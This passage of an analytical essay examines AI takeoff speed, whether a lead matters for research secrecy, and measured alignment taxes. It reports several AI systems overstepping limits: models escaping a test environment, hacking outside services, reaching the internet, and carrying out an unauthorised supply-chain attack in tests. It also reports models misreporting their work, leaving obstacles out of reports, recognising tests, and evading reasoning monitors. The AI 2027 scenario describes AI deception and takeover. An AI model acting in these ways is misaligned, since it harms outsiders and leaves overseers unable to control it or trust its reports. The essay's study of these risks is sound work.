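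OpenAI's public position has become less definite. In November 2025, in *AI Progress and Recommendations*, it called on the leading laboratories to share safety research and what they learn about new risks. But the principles that Altman published on 26 April 2026, the day before the trial of Musk's lawsuit began, contain no commitment about publishing research. They also do not repeat the promise to step aside for a safer project, as Euronews pointed out in *OpenAI just changed its principals. Here's what's changing* (2026). Altman writes that OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments and other AGI developers to solve serious safety problems before going further. He does not say what would start such a period or what OpenAI would share during it.

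## Gradual takeoff and models of self-accelerating AI research, 2018 to 2026

A short lead matters less the longer takeoff lasts. Paul Christiano made the best-known case for a long takeoff in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He called takeoff slow if the world economy doubles over some complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At 3% growth a year, the economy takes about 23 years to double, while doubling in four years requires about 19% a year. Even a slow takeoff in this sense would require faster growth than the world economy has ever had.

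### Christiano's case

Christiano expected somewhat weaker AI to transform the world before anyone built an AI that could take it over. Suppose a company can raise a certain sum to train an AI capable of taking over the world. Six months earlier, someone could have raised half as much to train an AI that would merely transform it, and made enormous profits in the meantime. A rival could also have spent less, earlier, to gain a large military advantage, then used it to take whatever the leader was building. So by the time anyone has an AI that would be decisive in today's world, the world will already have changed, and that AI will have to compete with others that are almost as good.

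Christiano expected the usefulness of AI to rise more smoothly than human abilities did, because AI companies try to make their systems as useful as possible at every stage. Human evolution is a possible objection to gradual takeoff. Chimpanzees have brains built much like ours but almost no technology, so a small improvement in design seems to have made a huge difference. Christiano replied that evolution selected chimpanzees for survival and reproduction rather than usefulness, and that an ability that isn't being selected for can change very quickly once it becomes relevant.

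He similarly argued that an AI that is mediocre at improving itself will come before one that is great at it. He still saw cause for concern, because a gradual takeoff would take only a few years and people could easily fail to use that time well.

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay at length in an online chat. Yudkowsky agreed that every powerful AI would have a slightly weaker predecessor, but denied that the predecessor would have nearly as much effect. He argued that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with most of the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions, and that chimpanzees have at least 95% of the human brain's machinery but have made less than a tenth of humans' progress toward reaching the Moon.

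Small differences in ability can also produce abrupt differences in behaviour. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators has a reason to avoid doing anything suspicious, because they would probably catch it. It loses that reason once it is certain it can hide everything. Its ability to conceal could therefore improve smoothly while its operators see no sign of trouble until a disaster happens.

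Yudkowsky thought Christiano had dismissed the comparison between chimpanzees and humans too easily. He argued that, whatever evolution was selecting for, a modest change to an ape's brain produced an animal that could make hand axes and, later, nuclear power stations. Designs with such general ability therefore exist, and an AI developer might find one before less general systems have had time to transform the economy. I think this is right, but it doesn't refute Christiano, who needed to show only that a sudden jump was unlikely, not that it was impossible.

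Yudkowsky expected the economy to grow at an ordinary 5% or so a year until the world ended abruptly. He thought growth was held back mostly by regulation and slow institutions. Scientists could already design a vaccine in a day, so an AI that did it in an hour would hardly bring the vaccine to patients any sooner. This is a good objection to measuring takeoff by economic output, since AI could become very powerful with little effect on growth statistics.

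Another problem with the measure is that it can count a takeoff as fast even when AI output grows at a steady rate. Suppose AI can do any human job, so that total output is human output plus AI output, and AI output triples every year. The economy first doubles within a single year when AI output goes from equalling human output to three times as much. Over the previous four years, AI output rose from almost nothing to match human output. With a little human growth added, the economy doubled in that period too, so the takeoff barely counts as slow. If AI output instead grows tenfold a year, the first one-year doubling begins when AI output is only an eighth of human output. No four-year doubling comes before that, so the takeoff counts as fast. A comment on *A slow takeoff might still look fast*, apparently by Christiano, works through the tripling case and raises his odds of a fast takeoff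 from 30% to between 40% and 50%.

### The point where AI overtakes its researchers

They disagreed most sharply about recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky again compared it to a nuclear reactor, where multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 have completely different results. He thought an AI that was mediocre at improving itself might come a month, or perhaps an hour, before one that was great at it.

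Christiano questioned the assumption that AI would overtake human researchers only once it was vastly faster than they were. If people double the ability of AI systems about once a year, AI should become the main source of progress when it can also double them about once a year. Progress would then be somewhat faster, but a doubling wouldn't take seconds. He imagined AI making the whole field twice as productive, then doubling productivity again six months later, and again three months after that. If the intervals kept halving, all the later doublings would fit within a year. Christiano's gradual takeoff therefore also ends in an intelligence explosion, but observers could see research speeding up beforehand.

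He allowed for one exception. He thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI for research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and later changed their minds. A developer or government that keeps AI out of AI research for safety's sake therefore gains time while the restriction lasts, but the change when it ends may be more sudden if the underlying systems have continued to improve.

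Yudkowsky said he found it hard to tell what Christiano's view ruled out, and Christiano had the same complaint about Yudkowsky's. Christiano did predict "crappy coding assistants, and then slightly less crappy coding assistants", which would greatly speed up programming well before anything more dramatic happened. That is a fair description of the next five years. Soon afterwards, the two compared their odds that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, with Christiano giving less than 4% and Yudkowsky at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached a gold-medal score. Yudkowsky's forecast was therefore better on mathematics and Christiano's on programming, but neither result is much evidence about the last stage of a takeoff, the only stage Yudkowsky claimed to be confident about.

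### Distance divided by speed

Tom Davidson modeled the speed of takeoff in a 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He defined takeoff as beginning when AI could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in the economy, weighted by their value in 2020, and ending when it could automate all of them. He used a measure called "effective compute", which combines the computing power used to train an AI with the quality of the algorithms. The length of takeoff is roughly the extra effective compute needed to get from 20% to 100%, divided by the rate at which developers add it.

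In his central case, the better AI needs about 3,000 times as much effective compute, and effective compute grows about twentyfold a year, so takeoff lasts just under three years. If the gap is only tenfold and growth is a hundredfold a year, takeoff lasts six months. If the gap is a hundred-million-fold and growth is about threefold a year, it lasts sixteen years. Progress is continuous in all three cases, and none of them depends on a missing insight that suddenly makes everything work.

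In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, Davidson gave about a 10% chance of a takeoff shorter than three months, 25% for less than a year, 50% for less than three years and 80% for less than ten, assuming that AGI arrives by 2100. He called the three-month figure especially fragile. He measured these takeoffs from the point when AI could do a fifth of all cognitive work. He expected AI to automate AI research before the rest of the economy, so by that point it would already be accelerating its own development. When he measured instead from the point when AI could do a fifth of AI research, the chance of a takeoff shorter than three years fell to about 30%.

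### The parameter r

Later work has concentrated on what could be the quickest part of the process, in which AI improves its own software while the amount of hardware stays the same. "Software" here includes the design of the network, the training method, the data, and the tools built around the finished model. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Davidson, asks what would happen once AI could do all the work of AI researchers. (Forethought is a research organisation in Oxford.)

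Eth and Davidson expect an initial jump in the size of the research workforce. The computing power used to train a leading model could afterwards run hundreds of thousands of copies of it, and millions within a few years. If each copy is as good as a top researcher, the workforce suddenly becomes enormous. The jump could be much smaller at first if an AI needs thousands of seconds of computing to match one second of an expert's thought. Eth and Davidson estimate that AI software currently doubles in efficiency about every six months, and guess that the doubling time might fall to a month or two.

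What happens after the jump depends on two opposing effects. Better software means more and better AI researchers on the same hardware. But researchers make the easy discoveries first, so each further improvement takes more work. Bostrom's equation has the same structure, but Eth and Davidson use a quantity that one can try to measure, called r. It is the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research effort ever put into it. If A is the level of the software and C is the cumulative research effort, then

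A is proportional to C^r

Cumulative effort has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) to double A, so each doubling of software needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. If AI does all the research, each doubling also doubles the labour available, so the next one takes 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 times as long. When r is 1, every doubling takes the same time and progress is exponential. When r is above 1, each doubling is faster than the last, and when r is below 1, each is slower.

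Eth and Davidson illustrate this with a single AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two AIs. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each doubling instead takes only half again as many papers as the last (2, 3, then 4.5), the doublings take 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months. In that case, any number of doublings would fit within eight months.

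The table shows how many days each doubling takes for four values of r, if the first takes a month. The rows for 0.7 and 3 follow Eth and Davidson's examples, and the others come from the formula.

| r | 1st doubling | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | Total for a 32-fold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 30 | 41 | 55 | 74 | 100 | 300 days |
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 150 days |
| 1.2 | 30 | 27 | 24 | 21 | 19 | 121 days |
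| 3 | 30 | 19 | 12 | 7.6 | 4.8 | 73 days |

If r stayed constant, software would become infinitely good after about 81 days in the bottom row and about nine months in the row above it. That can't happen, because a fixed amount of hardware limits how good software can get, and r has to fall towards zero as software approaches that limit. Eth and Davidson see no reason to expect the limit to lie just above the first AI that can replace human researchers. They point out that training such an AI would probably take far more computation than a human brain uses in growing up, which leaves a lot of room for improvement.

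Even the fading process in the top row gives a 32-fold improvement in ten months, which Eth and Davidson think is perhaps similar to a year of recent AI progress from software and hardware combined. That would be quite fast progress for systems that can already replace their own developers.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r from past data by comparing how fast software improved with how fast the number of people improving it grew. The institute Epoch AI did this for image recognition and got a central value of 1.4, with a 90% range from 0.8 to 2.4. Its central values for other kinds of software were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming (a standard way of finding the best plan under constraints), 1.6 for the amount of data that game-playing AIs need, and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Eth and Davidson made a rougher estimate for algorithms in general.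 The typical algorithm became about 28% more efficient each year while the number of programmers grew about 7%, which gives an r of around 4, but they warned against giving this estimate much weight.

These figures cover efficiency only. Eth and Davidson thought r should be higher when improvements made after training and entirely new abilities are included, and they estimated a range of about 1 to 4. But the historical data come from years when computing power was growing quickly. If researchers made some of their discoveries only because they could run larger experiments, estimates based on those data attribute too much of the progress to the researchers. Eth and Davidson therefore lowered their range to between 0.5 and 2. If r is 0.5, each doubling takes twice as long as the one before, and if r is 2, each takes about 30% less time. We therefore can't tell from their evidence whether r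 is above or below 1, although they think an explosion is "at least decently likely".

Davidson and Houlden, in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, then asked how far the process would go. They assigned ranges of values to the initial jump, r, the distance from the limits of software, and how much researchers get in one another's way as their number grows. They ran the model many times, drawing values at random from these ranges. They assumed that software could become between 10^6 and 10^16 times more efficient on the same hardware before reaching its limits.

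Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that AI would compress more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They counted a year of progress as the recent yearly gain from software and hardware together, although all the gains in their model come from software. The second probability is lower partly because software can improve only so far. If a year of recent progress is worth a tenfold gain, ten years require a ten-billion-fold gain, and software would reach its limit before then across much of the range they considered for that limit.

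The percentages look more precise than they are. A reader of the paper's LessWrong version objected that it doesn't stress enough how crude the estimates are, given that it runs to 40 pages and puts guesses through several economic models. The two Forethought reports also aren't independent evidence, since both rely heavily on the same Epoch estimates. If head counts are a bad measure of research effort in image recognition, both reports are wrong in the same way. The 60% is best read as the opinion of people who have thought carefully about the question and stated their assumptions.

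### Whether computing power stops the loop

The most serious objection to a software explosion is that AI researchers, human or artificial, learn by running experiments, and experiments need computers. Even a million brilliant AIs would soon be delayed without enough computers to run their experiments.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose that labour and computing power matter equally at the start, and that labour grows a thousandfold while computing power stays fixed. With an elasticity of 2, research output rises about 266-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, it never doubles, however much labour is added. The threshold between these two kinds of behaviour is an elasticity of 1.

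In a 2025 paper, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure the elasticity of substitution between labour and computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Two versions of their model gave opposite results. In the simpler version, labour could replace computing power well enough for an explosion to be possible. The other version assumed that useful experiments have to be close to the size of the largest current models, which have grown enormously. In that version, the two inputs were complements, so a shortage of either would hold back research.

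The answer therefore depends on whether small experiments are good enough. Eth and Davidson give some reasons to think they might be. OpenAI predicted certain properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. More efficient software also reduces the computing power needed for an experiment of a given size, and AIs with plenty of time to think could choose experiments more carefully and stop the unpromising ones early. But some methods that work in small models fail in large ones, and the only way to find out is to train a large one. Four companies over ten years are also a very small sample for predicting what millions of AIs would do.

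Training takes time as well, often several months for a leading model. This would slow an explosion if every improvement needed a new model, but developers could use some of the gains in efficiency to train models faster. If training becomes 30 times as efficient, a developer can train its next model with ten times the effective compute in a third of the time. Eth and Davidson think the need to train new models would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it.

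So far, AI does only part of the research, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) concludes that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself. The value of r could still be above 1, because r describes what would happen if AI did all the research. Suppose that doubling software quality currently raises total research effort by only 40%, because people and computers also limit research. Effort then grows as roughly the square root of software quality, and r would have to be above 2 for progress to accelerate without outside help. If AI takes over more of the work, the required value falls towards 1. The feedback could therefore become strong enough to sustain itself even if ideas stay just as hard to find.

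### AI 2027 as a worked case

In April 2025, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo published the scenario *AI 2027* with Scott Alexander, who had warned OpenAI about Dr. Amoral in 2015, and three others. *AI 2027* uses dates and numbers to work through the choice that the publication argument is about, though as a story it can't show that events will go this way.

AI 2027, a scenario published in April 2025, describes a fictional American company, OpenBrain, that uses each generation of its AI to help build the next. In early 2027 Chinese spies steal one of its models and give it to DeepCent, China's leading developer. By March, OpenBrain is running 200,000 copies of a system that programs as well as the best humans and much faster. The copies speed up algorithmic progress only about fourfold, because experiments still need computing power. By September a better system, Agent-4, is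 making about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week.

OpenBrain's safety researchers then find worrying but inconclusive evidence that Agent-4 is deceiving them and has goals of its own. DeepCent is about two months behind. At Agent-4's pace, two months bring more progress than eight years did at the old rate, so OpenBrain would give up a large lead by pausing. A committee of company leaders and government officials has to decide whether to pause.

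*AI 2027* has two endings. In one, the committee keeps Agent-4 working with quick fixes. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4, people gradually hand over control, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone. In the other, the committee restricts Agent-4, confirms that it has been lying, and shuts it down. The company goes back to an earlier model and builds safer systems whose reasoning people can read. Humanity survives, but a very small group controls the most powerful technology in the world.

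OpenBrain's lead (L) is two months and the safety delay (S) is longer, so by the earlier arithmetic it should lose if it slows down. It doesn't lose in the story because the government gives it the computing power of its American rivals. This protects a lead by a different means than keeping methods secret, and it works only if computing power is a real constraint.

Secrecy helps OpenBrain surprisingly little. The company publishes almost nothing about its best systems, but DeepCent is close behind anyway because of the theft. The public learns about Agent-4's behaviour only when somebody leaks a memo to the press. Outside researchers, who might have helped settle whether Agent-4 was dangerous, have not been able to study it. A different version of the scenario could give OpenBrain better security, so that its secrecy gained it a year to work on safety.

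### How long a lead has to be

The growth model gives a rough estimate of how long a lead must be to matter. Suppose two developers have the same hardware and follow the same path, but the follower starts 30 days later and learns nothing from the leader. The first doubling takes 30 days, so in every case the leader's software is exactly twice as advanced as the follower's when the follower starts. The table shows both developers' positions after the leader's fifth doubling.

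| r | Leader's advantage with a 30-day lead | Lead needed for a tenfold advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.2 times | 240 days |
| 1 | 2 times | 100 days |
| 1.2 | 2.9 times | 72 days |
| 3 | 10 times | 29 days |

When r is below 1, the follower catches up in relative terms without help, and when r is above 1, the gap widens. Nobody knows whether a tenfold software advantage would be decisive, and the answer must depend on what the software can do. A rival with ten times as much hardware would start roughly level with the leader. Still, the same one-month lead matters little in the top row but could be decisive in the bottom row.

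Publication matters less to a developer's lead in a slow takeoff. A careful developer that keeps its methods secret preserves an advantage that is shrinking anyway, and its secrets have more time to leak. But publication can still do harm, because careless developers have more time to read and use what others publish, and one of them could lose control of a dangerous AI while far behind the leaders. The best reason to withhold a method in a slow takeoff is that the method itself is dangerous, rather than that publishing it would make someone lose the race.

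Whether experiments that use little compute are good enough also bears on Bostrom's question of whether lone researchers or the owners of large computers gain more from publication. In either case, governments would struggle to detect a software explosion, since they mostly plan to monitor AI by tracking chips and large training runs. Eth and Davidson suggest that companies should measure their own software progress and report it to trusted outsiders.

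In a fast takeoff, the main difficulty for a policy of secrecy is timing. With r at 3, a 32-fold improvement takes about ten weeks, and a paper published in the eighth week will hardly help a rival that is still setting up its first experiments. Rivals have to rely on what they already know when the loop begins, so a developer has to stop publishing some time before then. Sutskever's plan for OpenAI to close gradually assumes that its staff could tell how close they were to building AI. They would have a year or more of visibly faster research to warn them if Christiano is right, but the warning might come only a month or an hour before the end if Yudkowsky is right, and the lead would then matter much more.

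## What it costs to make a model safe, 2019 to 2026

Whether a lead is long enough also depends on how much of it the careful developer must spend on safety. In 2013, Yudkowsky's reasons for expecting a long delay were theoretical, because nobody had a system worth testing them on. In a 2019 talk, Paul Christiano treated persuading developers to accept the alignment tax and lowering it as separate problems. Researchers have since measured parts of the tax on language models.

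Most of these measurements are of performance rather than money or time, because researchers can easily give a model the same test before and after safety training. The argument about publication depends on time, which outsiders can hardly measure.

The cost also depends on what "safe" means. Getting today's models to follow instructions and refuse to help with a bomb is much easier than having good grounds to trust a system that is better than its overseers at the work they are checking. Nearly all the measurements are of today's models, but Yudkowsky's claim was about systems that outperform their overseers.

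### Early measurements

In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) started with one of the easiest safety measures to apply. They gave a language model a prompt of about 4,600 words, consisting of 14 invented conversations in which an assistant is polite, helpful and accurate. They compared models of different sizes with and without the prompt.

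On two coding tests, the prompt made small models worse, apparently by confusing them, but models with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters did noticeably better with it. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered scores for models of every size, though the format of the questions mattered far more. Askell and colleagues therefore wrote of "bonuses" as well as taxes, but they warned that more intensive methods might still reduce performance.

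OpenAI soon measured one of these, training on human feedback (RLHF). In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers, and used the results to train GPT-3 into InstructGPT. InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on several standard tests, including two of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), one of choosing a sensible ending to a description (HellaSwag), and one of translating French into English.

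OpenAI then mixed some of GPT-3's pretraining into the RLHF. This reduced the performance losses on every test and put InstructGPT ahead of GPT-3 on HellaSwag. InstructGPT still trailed GPT-3 on DROP, SQuAD 2.0 and translation.

Turning GPT-3 into the largest InstructGPT model took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computing, less than 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3 itself. (A petaflop/s-day is the computing a machine does in a day at a million billion calculations a second.) Contractors and trial runs added to the cost, but according to Ouyang and colleagues the total was still a fraction of what GPT-3 had cost.

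The contractors preferred InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85% of the time. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3, which has 175 billion. For a company selling the model, this looks like a negative tax, because the training made the product much more valuable. In 2022 Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic also reported that RLHF raised their larger models' scores on many ordinary tests.

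But the model had mostly improved at doing what its user wanted. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when Ouyang and colleagues asked for respectful text, and much more toxic when they asked for toxic text. The result bears on control, since following instructions is part of what a developer needs from a powerful AI, but it covers only cases in which a contractor can recognise a good answer. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that by working on existing models they were not facing the problems that arise only with superhuman ones.

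### The tax on reasoning models

The tax reappeared in 2025 with reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Training a model to reason also weakens its tendency to refuse harmful requests, so a developer may add another round of safety training. *Safety Tax* (2025) measured how much capability a model loses in this round, using two sets of safety examples. DirectRefusal teaches a model to refuse with very little reasoning, while SafeChain includes longer reasoning.

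Training on DirectRefusal lowered reasoning accuracy by 15.2 points in a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and by 14.6 points in another model, LIMO. Training on SafeChain lowered it less but also restored less safety.

Fifteen points is a large loss, but it may reflect a clumsy method more than a conflict between safety and reasoning. The safety examples usually come from another model or from people, so training on them also changes how the model writes. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) tested this explanation by rewriting the examples to resemble the target model's own output before training on them. Average reasoning accuracy was 30.2% better than with ordinary training on the DirectRefusal dataset and 21.2% better than with ordinary training on R1-ACT, while safety held up. The less the examples resembled the model's own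 writing, the more reasoning ability the model lost. These gains are relative to a model that ordinary safety training had already damaged, so we can't tell from them how much of the reasoning loss remained.

*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) concluded that methods for reducing the tax still left a slight loss. But it defined the safety tax as something that safety training "will inevitably" cause, which settles by definition a question for experiments. The definition in *SAVeR²* (2026) is better:

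safety tax = J(θ₀) − J(θ) if this is positive, and otherwise zero

where J is the model's reasoning performance, θ₀ is the model before safety training and θ is the model after it. On this definition the tax can be zero, though never negative, since an improvement also counts as zero. *SAVeR²* proposes to avoid the loss by first teaching a model to reason about safety, then choosing training examples of moderate difficulty and rewarding it for results that can be verified. That researchers were still working on the problem in November 2026 suggests they had not eliminated the tax, at least for models that get their safety training last.

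### Turning a tax into a delay

A safety measure that reduces performance causes a delay if the developer has to make up the loss before its system is good enough. Suppose a developer's effective compute grows tenfold a year. A measure that requires 20% more compute for the same work sets the developer back by log(1.2) ÷ log(10) = 0.08 years, or about a month. If the measure doubles the compute needed, the delay is 3.6 months. Bostrom's hypothetical safe AI, which runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one, would be two years behind.

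The 20% is close to a real figure. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* described a system that watches the company's most capable models during training and testing. Detectors inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each word or part of a word, and pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI estimated that this used roughly 20% as much computing as running the models it monitored. Developers also use computing for work that needs no such monitoring, so the resulting delay is probably under a month.

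A month is a small part of the six- to eighteen-month leads in the earlier examples. Stopping work altogether could take much longer.

### OpenAI's two pauses

In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a controlled test environment and hacked into four services and Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI also had early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have what its policy calls critical ability in cyberattacks.

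On 18 August OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release, and had used the time to secure and test its research environments and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Fortune reported that smaller training runs, other research and product work continued.

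The other pause began on 20 September, after a research model in training used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm after 15 minutes, and the run stopped about two and a half hours later, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI then suspended training of its most capable models and had teams of AI agents look for other ways out. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's own services, some of which let them reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these and resumed training on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

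The two pauses add up to 25 days, but this is a poor estimate of the safety delay. OpenAI spent the time mostly on containment, meaning better ways to block and detect escape attempts, which is different from building an AI that wouldn't try to escape. The 11 days also reflect how long OpenAI was willing to wait, and full safety could have taken much longer. On 22 October the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported that a review earlier in the year had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's systems, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

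The pauses also don't show how much later OpenAI's next model arrived, because staff who can't train one model can plan another, and some of the security work was probably overdue anyway. They do show that a leading company sometimes accepts a delay of weeks after a serious incident, even when it has a strong rival.

Whether a delay of a few weeks matters depends on how fast AI is improving. At the pace of Agent-4 in *AI 2027*, an 11-day pause would give up about 19 months' worth of algorithmic progress.

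### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, the first version of Astra, in September 2026 and planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. On 28 September it said it would not release the newer model. In internal tests, GPT-6.1 Astra had sometimes acted beyond its authorisation without asking, and had given inaccurate accounts of what it had done. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying that "for anything regarding safety and alignment, there's a trade-off".

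The trade-off in this case was between persistence and restraint. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone than its predecessor to giving up on difficult tasks, which OpenAI calls "model laziness". But a model that pushes through obstacles may also push through a limit that somebody set on purpose. Jain described the balance as difficult to find, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*. Reasoning tests would miss this loss in performance, because it takes the form of unfinished tasks.

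OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, nearly two months after scrapping the earlier model (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026). The earlier model had been due in October, so customers waited between two and a half and seven weeks longer for an update. This is the closest thing to a measured safety delay at a leading company, but it's unclear how much the delay improved safety. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, thezvi quotes OpenAI's findings that the new model performed similarly to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. It also showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

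By these results, OpenAI was roughly back where it had been in September, but with a more capable model. thezvi argues that similar scores from a more capable model mean lost ground, because such a model needs to be more trustworthy and is harder to test. We also can't tell when GPT-6.2 Astra would have appeared if OpenAI had gone ahead with GPT-6.1.

Knowing when the safety work is finished is also difficult. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI designed a test of whether a model facing a hard or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and that GPT-6 Astra never did. The UK's AI Security Institute got the opposite ranking in its simulations. GPT-6 Astra completed an unauthorised supply-chain attack (tampering with software that other people rely on) in 29.2% of runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in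 6.3%, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns*.

Both results may be correct. The institute switched off OpenAI's standard safeguards and warned that the model may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation. But a developer who ran only OpenAI's test might have concluded that this problem was solved.

### Will the market pay for safety?

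Customers have little use for an AI that nobody can control. One can therefore argue that developers will do the safety work because a careless developer who skips it will have nothing to sell. The safety delay S would then be close to zero, because it counts only the time that a careless developer can save.

There is some evidence for this. Customers preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, OpenAI advertises GPT-6 Astra as "our most aligned model", and the faults that stopped GPT-6.1 Astra would have annoyed anyone who gave it a task.

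But customers pay for safety only where they can notice it. The July attack harmed Hugging Face and other outsiders, whose losses aren't included in the price of an OpenAI subscription. A model that behaves well only when someone is watching may sell just as well as a trustworthy one. And a developer doesn't have to sell its best AI to use it to build the next one, so customers have no influence during the period when an intelligence explosion would begin.

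Competition can also make developers less willing to wait. In 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate for the models it was building. It dropped this unconditional promise in the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect on 24 February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

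This is close to what the 2013 race model predicts, in which a leader takes fewer precautions when its rival is near. It is also a reasonable policy for a company that believes it is more careful than its rivals, because stopping in a close race would put one of them in front. But the policy complicates the argument about publication. If a careful developer waits only when it is well ahead, anything that shortens its lead may make it less careful, even if it still finishes first.

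A written policy is weaker evidence than behaviour, and OpenAI paused twice later in the year while Anthropic was close behind. But those pauses lasted days or weeks, and a safety problem that took a year to solve would be a much harder test. Rai notes that in September 2026 Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, both joined calls for the industry to slow down. One reason may be that neither company could wait a year by itself.

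### Present behaviour and superhuman systems

A more basic objection to the optimistic evidence is that good behaviour in present models is weak evidence about superhuman ones. As Christiano acknowledged, RLHF can reward answers that only look good. People will find such answers harder to spot when the system has more knowledge than they do. GPT-6.2 Astra shows signs of recognising tests, which is an early form of this problem because a model that recognises a test may behave differently elsewhere.

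Askell and colleagues shared the worry that aligning extremely capable AIs would be a different kind of problem. They thought the best response was to align present models first and study what changes as those models improve. Ouyang and colleagues also valued being able to find out what works.

The objection is hard to test because its supporters can dismiss any success achieved with a weaker system. But it is much weaker if takeoff is gradual, as is Yudkowsky's argument that an AI's goals have to be right the first time. The claim that a safe AI is much harder to build than an unsafe one is therefore most plausible if takeoff is hard.

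### Letting AI do the safety work

The safety delay would shrink if AI could do the safety research. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study carried out largely at Anthropic, tested this on ten kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals).

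Five AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on one kind at a time. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on a single chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent posted it on a forum for the others before trying again. The agents continued for up to 48 hours, or until the scores stopped improving.

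A method's score on each benchmark was the share of the possible improvement it achieved, so a method that raised a model from 60% to 80% scored 0.5. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores over three to five benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that significantly reduced the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions, so the agents were looking for ways to improve safety with little loss of performance.

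They found it for all ten kinds of behaviour. The best methods also worked on a benchmark that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety spent up to eight hours each on ideas for seven of the ten behaviours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Chen and colleagues point out that the comparison favoured the agents, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a result, while the agents' winning score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

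An early experiment in the same study is more relevant to the safety delay. Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet had most of its alignment training, using only changes to the training data. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the released model after Anthropic's full alignment training.

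If a weaker AI can do most of this work on a stronger one in under three days, the part of the safety delay spent fixing known faults may become very short. But somebody has to know about the faults first, and all ten behaviours already had tests. Chen and colleagues also did not check whether the improvements would survive further training on other tasks. They cite an argument by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues that automated researchers could be dangerous where results are hard to judge, because people may not notice their mistakes.

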